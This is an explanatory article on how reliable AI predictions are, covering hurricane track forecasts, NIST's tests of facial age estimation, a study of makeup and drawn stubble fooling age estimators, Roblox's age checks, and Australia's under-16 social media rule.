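Forecasts can have a low average error and still be hard to act on. Suppose one model's forecasts alternate between putting landfall 60 miles east and 60 miles west of the correct place, while another's put it 60 miles east every time. Both have the same average error, but officials using the first would keep changing which towns to evacuate.

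DeepMind's model behaved somewhat like this for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September 2026. Lowry reports that its track errors were substantially lower than any competitor's, including NHC's, but its early forecasts shifted far more from one to the next than NHC's did. For Isaias, by contrast, Brennan cited the AI models' consistency from run to run as a reason to trust them over the physics-based models.

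NHC adjusts its forecasts gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy to avoid sudden reversals. That loss has been small. From 2023 to 2025, NHC's four- and five-day Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate and more consistent than those of ECMWF's physics-based model and the GFS.

### Why forecasters combine models

Combining models works when their errors differ. If one forecast is 60 miles too far west and another is 40 miles too far east, their average is 10 miles off. HCCA's five-day track error in the Atlantic in 2025 was lower than that of every individual model in the comparison, including DeepMind's. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the models make. AI models that learned from the same data may share mistakes more often, as older AI models did on record-breaking heat.

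Blending forecasts can also make a good one worse. If two physics-based models were 300 km too far west and an AI model were 30 km too far west (invented figures resembling the situation before Isaias), an equal average would be 210 km off, seven times the AI model's error. NHC did better by favouring DeepMind's model, which forecasters had good reason to trust because of its record and consistency.

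It is hard to know in advance when to do that. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, an NPR story, Brennan explains that NHC blends the best models because every storm is different. In the same season as Isaias, DeepMind's model forecast the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific poorly and would have misled forecasters who relied on it alone.

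## Facial age estimation in the US government's standard test

Unlike weather forecasters, websites rarely find out whether their age estimates were right, so most evidence about the reliability of age estimation software comes from tests on photographs of people whose ages are on record. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the standard public test since September 2023. Developers anywhere in the world can submit an algorithm for free, at most once every four months.

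In the talk *FATE*, NIST researcher Hanaoka (2025) describes the test as a black box with sequestered data. Developers never see the photographs, so the test is a form of external validation. NIST doesn't see the developers' training data, so it can measure a weakness but usually can't explain it.

### Four collections of official photographs

The photographs come from US government files.

| Collection | Photos | Where officials took them | Quality |
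|---|---|---|---|
| Visas | 6.2 million | Consulates in Mexico | Small images, a few of them photographs of printed photos |
| Applications | 1.1 million | Interviews at US immigration offices | Even lighting, plain background, no glasses |
| Border crossings | 2.7 million | Webcams at US entry points | Often tilted heads and dark faces |
| Mugshots | 1.5 million | US police stations, after an arrest | Mostly sharp and well lit |

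Only the visa collection includes young children. The application and border photos start at age 14, and the mugshots at 18.

The visa photos give the longest record of progress, because NIST first used them in 2014. The lowest mean absolute error was 4.3 years in 2014 and 3.1 years in the May 2024 report. According to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, an algorithm from the US company ROC had reduced it to 2.3 years by the update of 6 November 2026, which covered up to 61 algorithms.

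### Which minors the published rates cover

Under the Challenge 25 rule, anyone with an estimated age below 25 is sent to a second check. The main measure for age checks is the share of minors wrongly accepted under this rule because their estimated age is 25 or older. Among the six algorithms in the May 2024 report, this share ranged from 4.7% for Incode's to 35.3% for Neurotechnology's on application photos.

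The tables by Hanaoka and colleagues show that these rates cover only 17-year-olds. Each rate is an average over 12 equally weighted groups, boys and girls from each of six regions of birth. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that the best rate on the same measure had fallen to 2.4% by October 2024. By August 2025 it had fallen to 1.9%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that an algorithm from the German company Dermalog reached 1.7% in May 2026.

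Most of the improvement in the best rate came in the first few months. The rates of 2.4% and 1.7% each have a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the true rates may not differ. The lowest of several dozen measured rates is also probably partly due to luck. New versions do not always improve on earlier ones. Dermalog's first two algorithms accepted 13.4% and 15.2% of 17-year-olds before its third reached 1.7%, while Incode's rate rose slightly from 4.7% in its first version to 5.3% in its second.

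Acceptance rates look much lower when 17-year-olds are pooled with younger teenagers, because software rarely mistakes a 14-year-old for a 25-year-old. In the August 2025 edition, Idemia's second algorithm accepted 1.9% of 17-year-olds but only 0.1% of 14-year-olds. When Hanaoka and colleagues pooled everyone aged 14 to 17, the algorithm's rates were 0.2% for boys and 0.9% for girls. The pooled figures also reflect the mix of nationalities among the applicants instead of weighting every region equally.

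The November 2026 analysis also uses pooled rates like these. Its best result on border photos, from the US company Intellicheck, was 0.2% for males and 0.3% for females. These figures cover all the under-age people in the sample and come from different photos than May's, so they don't show that the software had become several times safer since then.

For a shop, the rate for 17-year-olds is probably more useful, since they are more likely than younger children to try to buy alcohol. To combine the ages into a single score, Hanaoka and colleagues assumed for illustration that 60% of 17-year-olds and 1.1% of 13-year-olds would try to get past an age check. They call these numbers ad hoc and suggest that analysts replace them with local ones.

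Regula's algorithm accepts 12.0% of 20-year-olds at a threshold of 25. This is harmless where the legal age is 18 but a serious weakness where it is 21, as it is for alcohol in the United States. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* reports that raising the threshold to 28 reduces the share accepted to 3.1%.

### Why a safety margin is necessary and what it costs

A simplified example shows why a shop would set the threshold seven years above the legal age. Suppose that an algorithm has an MAE of 3 years and that its errors are normally distributed and unbiased, meaning that it overestimates as often as it underestimates. For normal errors, the standard deviation is the MAE multiplied by √(π/2), or about 3.76 years. The chance that a person of age *a* reaches a threshold *T* is then

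P(pass) = 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / 3.76)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For someone who has just turned 17, a threshold of 25 is 8 years away, or 2.13 standard deviations, which leaves a chance of about 1.7%.

| Threshold | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 30% | under 0.1% |
| 21 | 14% | 60% | 0.8% |
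| 25 | 1.7% | 91% | 9% |
| 28 | 0.2% | 98% | 30% |

With no safety margin, two in five 17-year-olds would get through. A threshold of 25 stops nearly all of them, but it also sends about nine in ten 20-year-olds, who are old enough, to a second check. In NIST's test, Idemia's second algorithm came close to these figures at a threshold of 25, accepting 1.9% of 17-year-olds and sending 90% of 20-year-olds to a second check.

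Under Challenge 25, more accurate software would hardly reduce the burden on young adults. NIST measures inconvenience as the average share of people aged 18 to 71 whose estimated age falls below the threshold, with each year of age counting equally. An estimator that was never wrong would still stop everyone aged 18 to 24. These are 7 of the 54 ages, so its inconvenience score would be 13%. Idemia's algorithm scored 14.0% and Regula's 12.6%, so nearly all of the inconvenience comes from the rule itself. An algorithm can score far below 13% only by overestimating the ages of many young adults. An algorithm from Viante.AI scored 3.6%, but it also accepted 37% of 17-year-olds. More accurate software would, however, allow a shop or website to lower the threshold without letting in more minors.

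### Why average error predicts the pass rate poorly

Most algorithms with an MAE of about 3 years do worse than the example suggests. In August 2025, four algorithms had an MAE of 3.1 years on application photos of people aged 18 to 24, but they accepted between 5.3% and 10.8% of 17-year-olds under Challenge 25.

One reason is that algorithms tend to overestimate the ages of younger people and underestimate those of older people, as Biometric Update's August 2026 analysis found. The same bias towards middle values smooths weather forecasts. In the example, adding two years to every estimate would raise the share of 17-year-olds who pass a threshold of 25 from 1.7% to about 5.5%. Large errors may also be more common in reality than in a normal distribution.

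An algorithm's average error can rise without it wrongly accepting more minors. Idemia's second version had a higher MAE than its first on mugshots (2.4 years against 2.1) and visa photos (3.5 against 2.8), and the same MAE on application photos. On the application photos, it accepted 1.9% of 17-year-olds, compared with 2.4% for the first version, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

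The errors also vary from person to person. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000 in much the same pose, and NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures. All six algorithms in the first report overestimated his age, often by around five years, and their estimates for consecutive days differed by 1.6 to 2.9 years on average. If the software consistently overestimates some teenagers' ages, as it does Kalina's, then a 1.7% pass rate among 17-year-olds could mean that a few pass on most attempts and the rest almost never do.

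A photograph of the same person at a known age helps correct for this. According to Hanaoka's talk, giving Idemia's first algorithm such a photo reduced its MAE from 3.0 to 2.0 years. But a website would then need a verified earlier photo of each user.

### Sex and region of birth

NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity and groups 34 countries into East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South-East Asia and South Asia. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds wrongly accepted under Challenge 25 in the August 2025 edition. It lists six of the 12 groups, but the average covers all 12. The highest rates have a margin of error of about four or five percentage points.

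| Algorithm | Average | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.4% | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics, second version | 4.8% | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti, third version | 6.7% | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog, second version | 15.2% | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |

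Innovatrics' rate of wrong acceptances averages 4.8% across twelve groups but is 17% for East African girls. Their rate contributes only about 1.4 points to the average, and the other eleven groups average 3.7%. An app with mostly East African users would therefore wrongly accept far more girls than the average suggests. In Eastern Europe, it would wrongly accept fewer.

Girls generally had higher rates than boys, but the group with the worst results varied by algorithm. Dermalog's second version was worst for East European and East Asian girls and better for East African girls. A buyer therefore can't tell which group a product handles worst without checking that product's results.

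The overall average acceptance rate fell from 35.3% with Neurotechnology's first algorithm to 16.9% with its second, but some groups saw no improvement. Among 17-year-old boys, the rate fell from 84% to 10% for those born in West Africa and from 76% to 12% for those born in East Africa. It stayed at 36–37% for boys from East Asia and at 20% for boys from South Asia.

Such differences could come from a lack of training photos from some regions or from a bias the developer had not corrected. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. If official birth dates are less accurate for some countries, the test would also count those inaccuracies as errors by the software.

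The differences affect adults too. On application photos of 24-year-olds, algorithms on average accepted 70% of East African men but only 51% of East European women, according to Biometric Update's August 2026 analysis. These women would therefore have to show a document more often. The software wrongly accepts more minors from groups whose ages it overestimates and wrongly blocks more adults from groups whose ages it underestimates.

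The gap between groups has narrowed but not closed. Innovatrics' fourth algorithm had the smallest spread in the November 2026 edition, but its average error at a given age still differed by about two years between the groups it made look oldest and youngest. The six regions exclude the Americas and Western Europe, so this comparison offers no direct evidence about people born there.

### Photo type and resolution

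The same software can give quite different results on different photographs. The table shows the August 2025 MAE, in years, for people aged 18 to 24.

| Algorithm | Mugshots | Applications | Border crossings | Visas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Idemia, second version | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Yoti, third version | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Brno University of Technology | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.5 |

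A developer who tested the Brno algorithm only on mugshots would have had no warning that its average error on the visa photos was above ten years. This looks like a distribution shift, but the collections differ in both the people and the cameras, so the table alone doesn't show which difference raised the error.

Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms did worse on border photos than on application photos of people with the same demographics, which suggests the images are the cause. They have not worked out how much is due to head angle, lighting or sharpness. Some algorithms were exceptions. Unissey's accepted 19.1% of 17-year-olds on application photos in the first report, but 13.0% on border photos according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*. That was the lowest border rate of the six algorithms, so Incode's, which had the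 lowest rate on application photos at 4.7%, must have accepted at least 13.0% on border photos.

NIST now also measures how error varies with the number of pixels between the eyes, using mugshots of white men aged 18 to 30. Yoti's fifth algorithm had the lowest error in November 2026, at 1.7 years. Using one narrow group helps isolate the effect of resolution, but it doesn't show whether low resolution increases error more for women, teenagers or people with darker skin.

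By that date, only one of the 61 algorithms, Idemia's third, accepted fewer than 1% of under-age people for both sexes, at both the British and US drinking-age thresholds, and on every type of photo in the test. Five accepted fewer than 1.5% under the same conditions. These rates again pool people of different ages, so the rate for 17-year-olds alone would probably be higher.

### Ages 13 to 16

A Challenge 25 rate is little help for social media rules, which often set age limits within the teenage years. In NIST's first report, the MAE for ages 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 years for Yoti's algorithm to 5.2 years for Neurotechnology's. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* gives 1.88 years for Yoti's next version, in October 2024. That version had a true positive rate of 0.57, which presumably means it placed 57% of these teenagers in the correct age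 band. Its false positive rate for children aged 8 to 12 was 8.3%.

In November 2026, Innovatrics' fourth algorithm had the lowest error for teenagers, 1.45 years on visa photos. This figure covers ages 13 to 17, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Age estimates are typically more accurate for teenagers than for adults, probably because faces change quickly as people grow up.

Even so, an MAE of 1.5 years is large when the limit is 16. With this MAE and the same simplifying assumptions as before, about 30% of people who have just turned 15 would pass a threshold of 16. Raising the threshold to 18 would reduce this to about 5.5%, but would also stop about 86% of those who have just turned 16, many of whom may have no document to prove their age.

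Updates can also make age estimates less accurate for children. The November 2026 edition included a new version of Shufti's algorithm. Its average error fell from 10.3 to 5.9 years for adults aged 65 and over, but rose from 2.9 to 11.9 years for children. A website that installed the new version to improve accuracy for older customers could have made its checks on children much less reliable.

### What the test leaves out

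None of NIST's four collections consists of phone selfies, which many online checks use. Accuracy on selfies could be higher or lower than in NIST's test. Yoti reports about 150 pixels between the eyes in its typical live checks, compared with an average of 38 in the border photos, so a selfie may contain more detail. But people take selfies in dark rooms and at odd angles.

Yoti trains its software mainly on closely cropped selfies. When the company tested it on similar images, 0.04% of 14- to 17-year-olds passed an age threshold of 25. On NIST's application photos, Yoti's third algorithm accepted 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls in that age range. The type of photo may not explain the whole gap, since Yoti's figure may come from a newer version and a different mix of ages. NIST's test is independent, but its photos differ from those the software normally processes. Yoti tested on more realistic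 photos that it chose itself. A buyer would need an independent test on selfies from people like its own users, at the threshold it would use.

NIST (2024) announced plans for more varied photographs to cover uses such as online safety, and a year later Hanaoka promised in a talk a high-resolution collection of photographs of people aged 14 to 99. But the four evaluations covered in Biometric Update's November 2026 analysis still relied on visa, application, border and police photos.

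The people in those photos had little reason to try to look older. The test excludes deliberate disguise and cosmetics. It also excludes liveness checks, which try to detect a picture or mask in place of a real person, and live sessions in which a user can try again. Estimates for the same face vary between images, so a teenager allowed ten attempts has a better chance of passing than one allowed a single attempt.

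The test also doesn't cover the procedure that follows the estimate, which can matter more than the software. Suppose 1,000 people aged 17 try to get into a website for adults, and the face check wrongly accepts 17 of them. The other 983 go on to a second check. If it fails to stop one in twenty, another 49 get in, nearly three times as many as the face check let through.

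## Age checks when appearance is altered

Unlike the people in NIST's photographs, a child who wants a social media account has a reason to try to look older. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measures how much superficial changes to a child's face affect an age check. The researchers digitally altered photographs of children and counted how often seven models estimated that the children were 13 or over, the minimum age on Instagram and Facebook.

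### The same child with and without the alteration

The photographs came from three widely used collections, UTKFace, Adience and FairFace. UTKFace records exact ages, and the researchers took children aged 6 to 12 from it. The other two give only age ranges, and one Adience range runs from 8 to 13, so the study probably counts a few 13-year-olds as too young.

A program located the features of each face and drew one of four simple overlays on it: beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick. The overlays look artificial, roughly like marker pen or ordinary cosmetics. Each child appears once unaltered and once with each overlay, and nothing else in the picture changes, so any change in a model's answer must be caused by the overlay. NIST's comparisons between types of photograph can't isolate a cause this way.

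Three of the models are dedicated age or face-attribute networks, two are vision-language models adapted to predict age groups, and two are general-purpose models that the researchers asked for an age in years. All seven are openly available. None is a commercial age check, so the results don't show how any vendor's product would perform.

The main measure is the flip rate, which is the share of the minors rejected on the unaltered photograph whom the model accepts after the alteration. Averaged over all models and collections, the flip rate was 20.8% for stubble, 9.9% for lipstick, 4.8% for eye makeup and 2.5% for a moustache.

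In the table, each figure is a model's average over the three collections. All but the MAE are calculated from the published results.

| Model | MAE, unaltered photos | Minors wrongly accepted, unaltered | Flip rate, stubble | Flip rate, lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.2 years | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| ViT-Age | 3.3 years | 7% | 23% | 3% |
| FairFace | 3.4 years | 9% | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4 years | 5% | 11% | 8% |
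| MiVOLO | 5.1 years | 17% | 55% | 11% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.3 years | 18% | 16% | 28% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 9.0 years | 28% | 18% | 12% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of robustness. LLaVA-1.6 and ViT-Age had almost the same average error, but stubble flipped about eight times as many of ViT-Age's correct rejections as LLaVA-1.6's. The researchers don't know why LLaVA-1.6 was so robust. MiVOLO raises the average flip rate for stubble considerably, and without it the average would be about 15%.

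The flip rate counts only changes from correct rejection to acceptance, so almost any change to an image would produce some flips among children whose estimates were already close to 13. For example, the moustache flipped 2.5% of the correct rejections, but the overall share of minors correctly rejected hardly changed because the moustache lowered other children's estimates. Stubble, by contrast, raised the average estimate for every model on every collection, by 2.9 years overall, and the share of minors wrongly accepted rose from about 12% to 29%.

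These rates also depend on the threshold, which the researchers set at the minimum age itself. Adding 2.9 years to an estimate of 11 puts it above a threshold of 13 but not above 16. A check with a safety margin, such as Challenge 25, should therefore be harder to get past. However, MiVOLO added around 7 to 9 years for stubble, which is more than most margins would allow for.

### Differences by sex and ethnic group

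In the FairFace collection, where the children were 3 to 9 years old, stubble flipped 24.0% of correct rejections for Indian children, 23.7% for Black children, 17.7% for white children and 13.9% for East Asian children. For lipstick, the rate was highest for Black children (11.4%) and lowest for East Asian children (6.1%).

Girls had higher rates than boys for all four alterations. The relative gap was widest for eye makeup (4.8% for girls and 2.4% for boys). The rates were 10.2% and 7.8% for lipstick, and 19.2% and 17.9% for stubble. They were nearly equal for moustaches, at 2.0% and 1.9%.

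The group figures come without margins of error and are averages across seven very different models. MiVOLO alone accounts for nearly half of the stubble average on this collection, so a gap between ethnic groups could come largely from MiVOLO.

### Why stubble adds years

In the photographs used to train age estimators, faces with stubble nearly always belong to adults. A network that raises its estimate when it detects stubble will therefore usually be right, and stubble is easier to detect than the subtle changes in bone and skin that come with age. Stubble becomes a shortcut, much as a chest X-ray model can use a chest drain to identify a collapsed lung. Sarridis and colleagues distinguish facial hair from accidental cues because growing up causes it. Facial hair is a misleading cue only when someone imitates it.

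Testing on ordinary photographs from another country would probably not reveal this weakness, because facial hair is associated with adulthood there too. The distribution shift comes from users changing their behavior. Once children know that a check responds to facial hair, some will submit images of themselves with fake stubble, which changes the relation between the image and the correct answer.

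The experiment shows that the overlays cause the errors, but it is weaker evidence that the models use these features as a shortcut for judging adulthood. An artificial mark might confuse a network for other reasons, and the study has no control with meaningless marks, like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays. A second set of images, in which an image generator added realistic versions of the same features, gives some support for the shortcut. The flip rate rose to 36.3% for beards and from 2.5% to 15.7% for moustaches. If crude drawing were merely confusing the models, realistic hair should have had less effect. However, the generator may have aged the faces in other ways, and realistic lipstick had slightly less effect than drawn lipstick.

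### Retraining with altered images

As a remedy, the researchers kept the main part of each model unchanged and trained a small new classifier on the numbers it produces. They trained it on FairFace pictures plus altered pictures of children, which made up as little as 1% of the under-age images. They compared ordinary training with several methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. BPA worked best at the 1% level. It groups similar images into clusters and gives more weight to examples that contradict the shortcut, without needing anyone to label them.

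| Flip rate for stubble, FairFace collection | Original model | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 61.4% | 34.3% | 3.7% |
| Average of seven models | 18.5% | 11.3% | 3.2% |

BPA also brought MiVOLO's accuracy on minors under the most damaging alteration to 93.0%, compared with 59.2% after ordinary training. The models had evidently extracted enough information to distinguish most children with altered appearances from older people, but used it poorly in their original age estimates.

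These results warrant caution for two reasons. The scores count only minors, so they don't show how many older users the new classifiers would wrongly block, and a classifier that rejected everybody would get a perfect score. The researchers also added the overlays only to pictures of children and used the same overlays in the test. A classifier could therefore do well by learning that drawn stubble means a child, a new shortcut that might not help against an alteration that looks different.

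### What children say they do

Surveys suggest that most children who get past age checks don't need to alter their faces. *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report from the UK online safety organisation Internet Matters, surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents in September and October 2025. Thirty-two percent of the children said they had got past an age restriction in the previous two months. The shares below overlap because children could name more than one method.

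| What the child did | Share of all children | Where the check went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated a false birth date | 13% | The site relied on the child's word |
| Used someone else's login | 9% | The check, if any, applied to the account's owner |
| Used someone else's device | 8% | The same |
| Hid their location with a VPN | 7% | The site may have applied another country's rules |
| Used someone else's ID | 6% | The document belonged to another person |
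| Gave a face check an unrelated photo | 3% | The software estimated the wrong person's age |

None of these cases requires the software to misjudge a face. A false birth date involves no AI, and most of the others are errors in the procedure. Seventeen percent of parents said they had helped their child get past a check, and another 9% said they had allowed it.

The share of children who used an unrelated photo (3%) looks small partly because few children had been given a facial age check. About half (53%) had encountered an age check of some kind, and 37% of those, or about 20% of the whole sample, reported facial age recognition. If all the children who used an unrelated photo were in that group, they made up roughly one in seven of its members.

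Drawn facial hair came up only in focus groups, which involved 23 children and 21 parents. One mother reported that a check had estimated her 12-year-old son's age as 15 after he drew on a moustache. Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there's a solution* lists drawn facial hair among the ways the 32% got past checks, but the survey has no figure for it.

A larger survey for the UK government did cover appearance. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026, of whom 39% had at some time got past a check. Among those who did so by pretending to be someone older, 45% had given a false birth date and 6% (about 1.4% of all the children) had used altered images or disguises. Both surveys rely on children's own accounts, and neither measures how often an altered face fails to fool a check.

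The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* argues that a false birth date shows that age assurance was absent, not that it failed. The association represents the industry, but it is right on this point. It also blames successful disguises on poor implementation and says that a drawn moustache should not defeat credible liveness detection. This is less convincing, because a child with a drawn moustache is still a real person in front of the camera. Unless the system also looks for disguises, the age estimate itself has to stay accurate despite them.

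Face analysis can also give the wrong age for children who do nothing to deceive it. A 12-year-old boy told Internet Matters that the gaming platform Roblox had estimated his age as 15, so he was chatting with older people than he should have been.

### Roblox's age checks for chat

Roblox began requiring age checks for chat in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in early December 2025, and everywhere else it offers chat in January 2026. Users take a face check, which uses software from the company Persona, or can show an ID if they are old enough. Roblox then puts them in one of six age groups, from under 9 to 21 and over. By default, they can chat with their own group and the ones directly above and below it.

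Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* (2026) reports that the software had a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for under-18s in tests by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a UK testing body. Roblox's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that estimates were accurate to within one or two years for people aged about 5 to 25, but that some people would always fall well outside the usual range.

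An average error of 1.4 years is small for an age estimate based on a face, but large when an age group spans only three years. If we assume, as a simplification, that errors are normally distributed and unbiased, as we did earlier for NIST's results, a child of fourteen and a half, in the middle of the 13-to-15 group, has about a 39% chance of being placed outside it. Most such errors move a user by one group, but that changes whom they can talk to. For example, a 12-year-old placed in the 13-to-15 group can chat with 17-year-olds.

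Larger errors appeared within days of the worldwide launch of Roblox's age checks. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck*, citing Wired, reported that the system had classed some children as adults and some adults as children. A mother told Destructoid that it had estimated her 10-year-old daughter's age as 16. The French child-protection association e-Enfance describes a boy whom the system classed as an adult. His mother said she found no way to reverse the decision.

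These cases show that serious errors occur but not how common they are. Eastern Eye's *Roblox found parents helping children bypass age checks using their own faces* reports that Roblox does not publish its misclassification rate. By the end of January 2026, about 65 million daily users had completed a check, and Roblox classed 73% of them as under 18. An error rate of one in a thousand among that many children would put about 47,000 of them in an adult group.

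Some children ended up in adult groups even though the software made no error. Kaufman said recordings from the company's own validation tests showed children handing the phone to a parent, who then completed the check.

To correct mistakes, Roblox has added a single reset for users classed as 18 or over and a single correction by a parent, in addition to ID checks (*Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age*, 2026). But these only work if someone wants the mistake corrected. Children in the Internet Matters focus groups said they had kept using platforms that overestimated their age. An adult who wants to contact children has even less reason to report being classed as a teenager.

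Roblox also monitors behaviour and asks for another check when someone's pattern of play doesn't fit their recorded age. Sarridis and colleagues warn that their results apply only to analysis of the face. They leave open whether a child accepted because of an altered appearance would also get past a system that uses additional signals of this kind, such as account and network activity. In a written response to Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, Roblox acknowledged that users can borrow accounts and share devices, and said it was still assessing the overall effect of its age checks.

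## Australia's under-16 social media rule: from technology trial to live platforms

Roblox chose to introduce age checks, and only for chat. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts at all: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. The government had already paid for a large trial of age-checking technology, so readers can compare what testers measured with what the platforms later used.

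The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" rather than achieve perfect results. Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online* explains that the law penalises companies but not children or parents, and that online games and standalone messaging apps are exempt. For privacy reasons, platforms may not rely on government ID alone, so they need other ways to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

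### What the trial tested

The Age Check Certification Scheme, the UK body that tested Roblox's software, ran the trial and published its results in August 2025. According to its main report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial, Part A* (2025), 48 companies took part. Testers tried the technology on about 1,250 to 1,300 people at 11 sites, mostly schools, in five states and territories. They also used "mystery shoppers", who tried the systems as customers would. The trial was meant to assess whether the technology works in general rather than whether each product does, so it did not rank the products. The main conclusion was that age checks can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively".

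The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial, Part D* (2025), a separate volume on facial age estimation, reports results for ages near 16. The table shows how often software from six companies accepted people as 16 or over.

| True age | Accepted as 16 or over | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | 25% |
| 13 | 38% | 38% |
| 14 | 59% | 59% |
| 15 | 73% | 73% |
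| 16 | 86% | 14% |
| 17 | 91% | 9% |
| 18 | 98% | 2% |
| 19 | 94% | 6% |
| 20 | 96% | 4% |
| 21 and over | 99% | 1% |

The software wrongly accepted nearly three in four 15-year-olds and wrongly blocked about one in seven 16-year-olds. If it had overestimated ages as often as it underestimated them, it would have accepted fewer than half of the 15-year-olds, so it must have overestimated most of their ages. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, its estimates were a little over two years too high on average.

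The testers left two more companies out of these figures because their software did consistently badly at this age limit, so the full field was worse than the table suggests. The result for 15-year-olds comes from only 374 tests, which could include the same child tested by several companies' software. The report's text gives rates of wrongly blocked users of 8.5% at age 16 and 2.6% at age 17, which are lower than the rates in its own table. They nearly match the table's figures for people a year older, so someone may have misread a column.

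The Age Check Certification Scheme calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect face software to enforce an exact age limit. It advises platforms to add a safety margin, often of two or three years, and to send borderline cases to another check.

The testers also reported broadly consistent results across demographic groups. But the Guardian later analysed the trial data and found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or South-East Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*.

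### Why 92% accuracy for adults says little about 15-year-olds

When the law took effect, Sims reported in *Australia's under-16 social media ban triggers confusion, workarounds, and privacy fears* that face scans were 92% accurate for users over 18, with larger errors for teenagers. In the trial's original wording, most systems had a true positive rate of at least 92% for the 18+ limit "when estimated age ≥ 19", which presumably means that they let in people estimated to be 19 or older.

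A true positive rate is the share of eligible people, in this case adults, whom a system accepts. It does not count children, so software that let everyone in would score 100%. A high score is also easy to get because most adults are well above the age limit. Software that estimates a 40-year-old's age as 30 still lets that person in.

For the Australian law, the software has to tell whether someone is under 16. Suppose 100 people aged 15 and 100 aged 16 take the check. By the trial's figures, it would accept 86 of the 16-year-olds and reject 27 of the 15-year-olds. That is 113 right answers out of 200, or about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

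### Age inference, which nobody tested

The trial also covered age inference, which relies on clues such as a person's activity, email address or purchases. But the evaluators only interviewed nine companies and read their documents. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial, Part E* (2025) states that they did no hands-on testing and did not validate any system's accuracy. They still concluded that inference was "viable and effective in a variety of use cases". They could judge from this evidence whether the companies' reasoning was plausible, but not how many children a system would find.

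The strongest clues the evaluators discussed are of little use for telling 16-year-olds from 15-year-olds. Being on the electoral roll or having a credit card indicates that someone is at least 18, and most 16-year-olds have neither. The evaluators were cautious about general browsing behaviour and app preferences, which are much closer to what a social media platform can observe.

The trial also did little to show how children would get past the checks in practice. The testers considered technical attacks, such as holding a photograph up to the camera. But Colm Gannon of the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, who advised the project, told Reuters that when advisers raised circumvention, they "kept on being told" that it wasn't part of the trial. Some advisers said they had warned that the trial wasn't testing real-life methods, including the simplest one, giving a false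 birth date.

### How the checks work in sequence

On most of the platforms, the checks now work roughly like this:

1. The user states a birth date. The platform refuses an account to anyone who admits to being under 16.
2. Inference software looks for signs that an account holder is younger than they claimed.
3. If the software flags the account, or someone reports it, the platform asks for a face check or a document.

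Platforms say that this follows guidance from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, to begin with checks that cause little inconvenience. The sequence spares most adults from scanning their face or passport. Its weakness is that a child who lies about their age reaches the accurate check only if an earlier step singles them out. Leaving aside reports from other users, the share of these children whom the platform stops is

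share stopped = share flagged by inference × share of flagged children whom the last check stops

The table applies this to 1,000 children under 16 who claim to be older. The 27% is the trial's rate for 15-year-olds, and the other percentages are invented.

| Flagged by inference | Stopped by the last check, if flagged | Children stopped | Children who keep their accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 27 | 973 |
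| 10% | 95% | 95 | 905 |
| 10% | 100% | 100 | 900 |
| 50% | 95% | 475 | 525 |
| 100% | 95% | 950 | 50 |

If age inference flags 100 of every 1,000 children and the final check stops 95% of those flagged, 95 children are stopped. Making the final check perfect would stop only five more, while flagging 500 children and keeping the same final check would stop 380 more.

A spokesperson for the regulator told Kaye that increasingly strict checks, if implemented correctly, ensure "there is no single point of failure". That would be true if every user had to pass every check, but in the sequence above, a child who has lied about their age only has to avoid being flagged.

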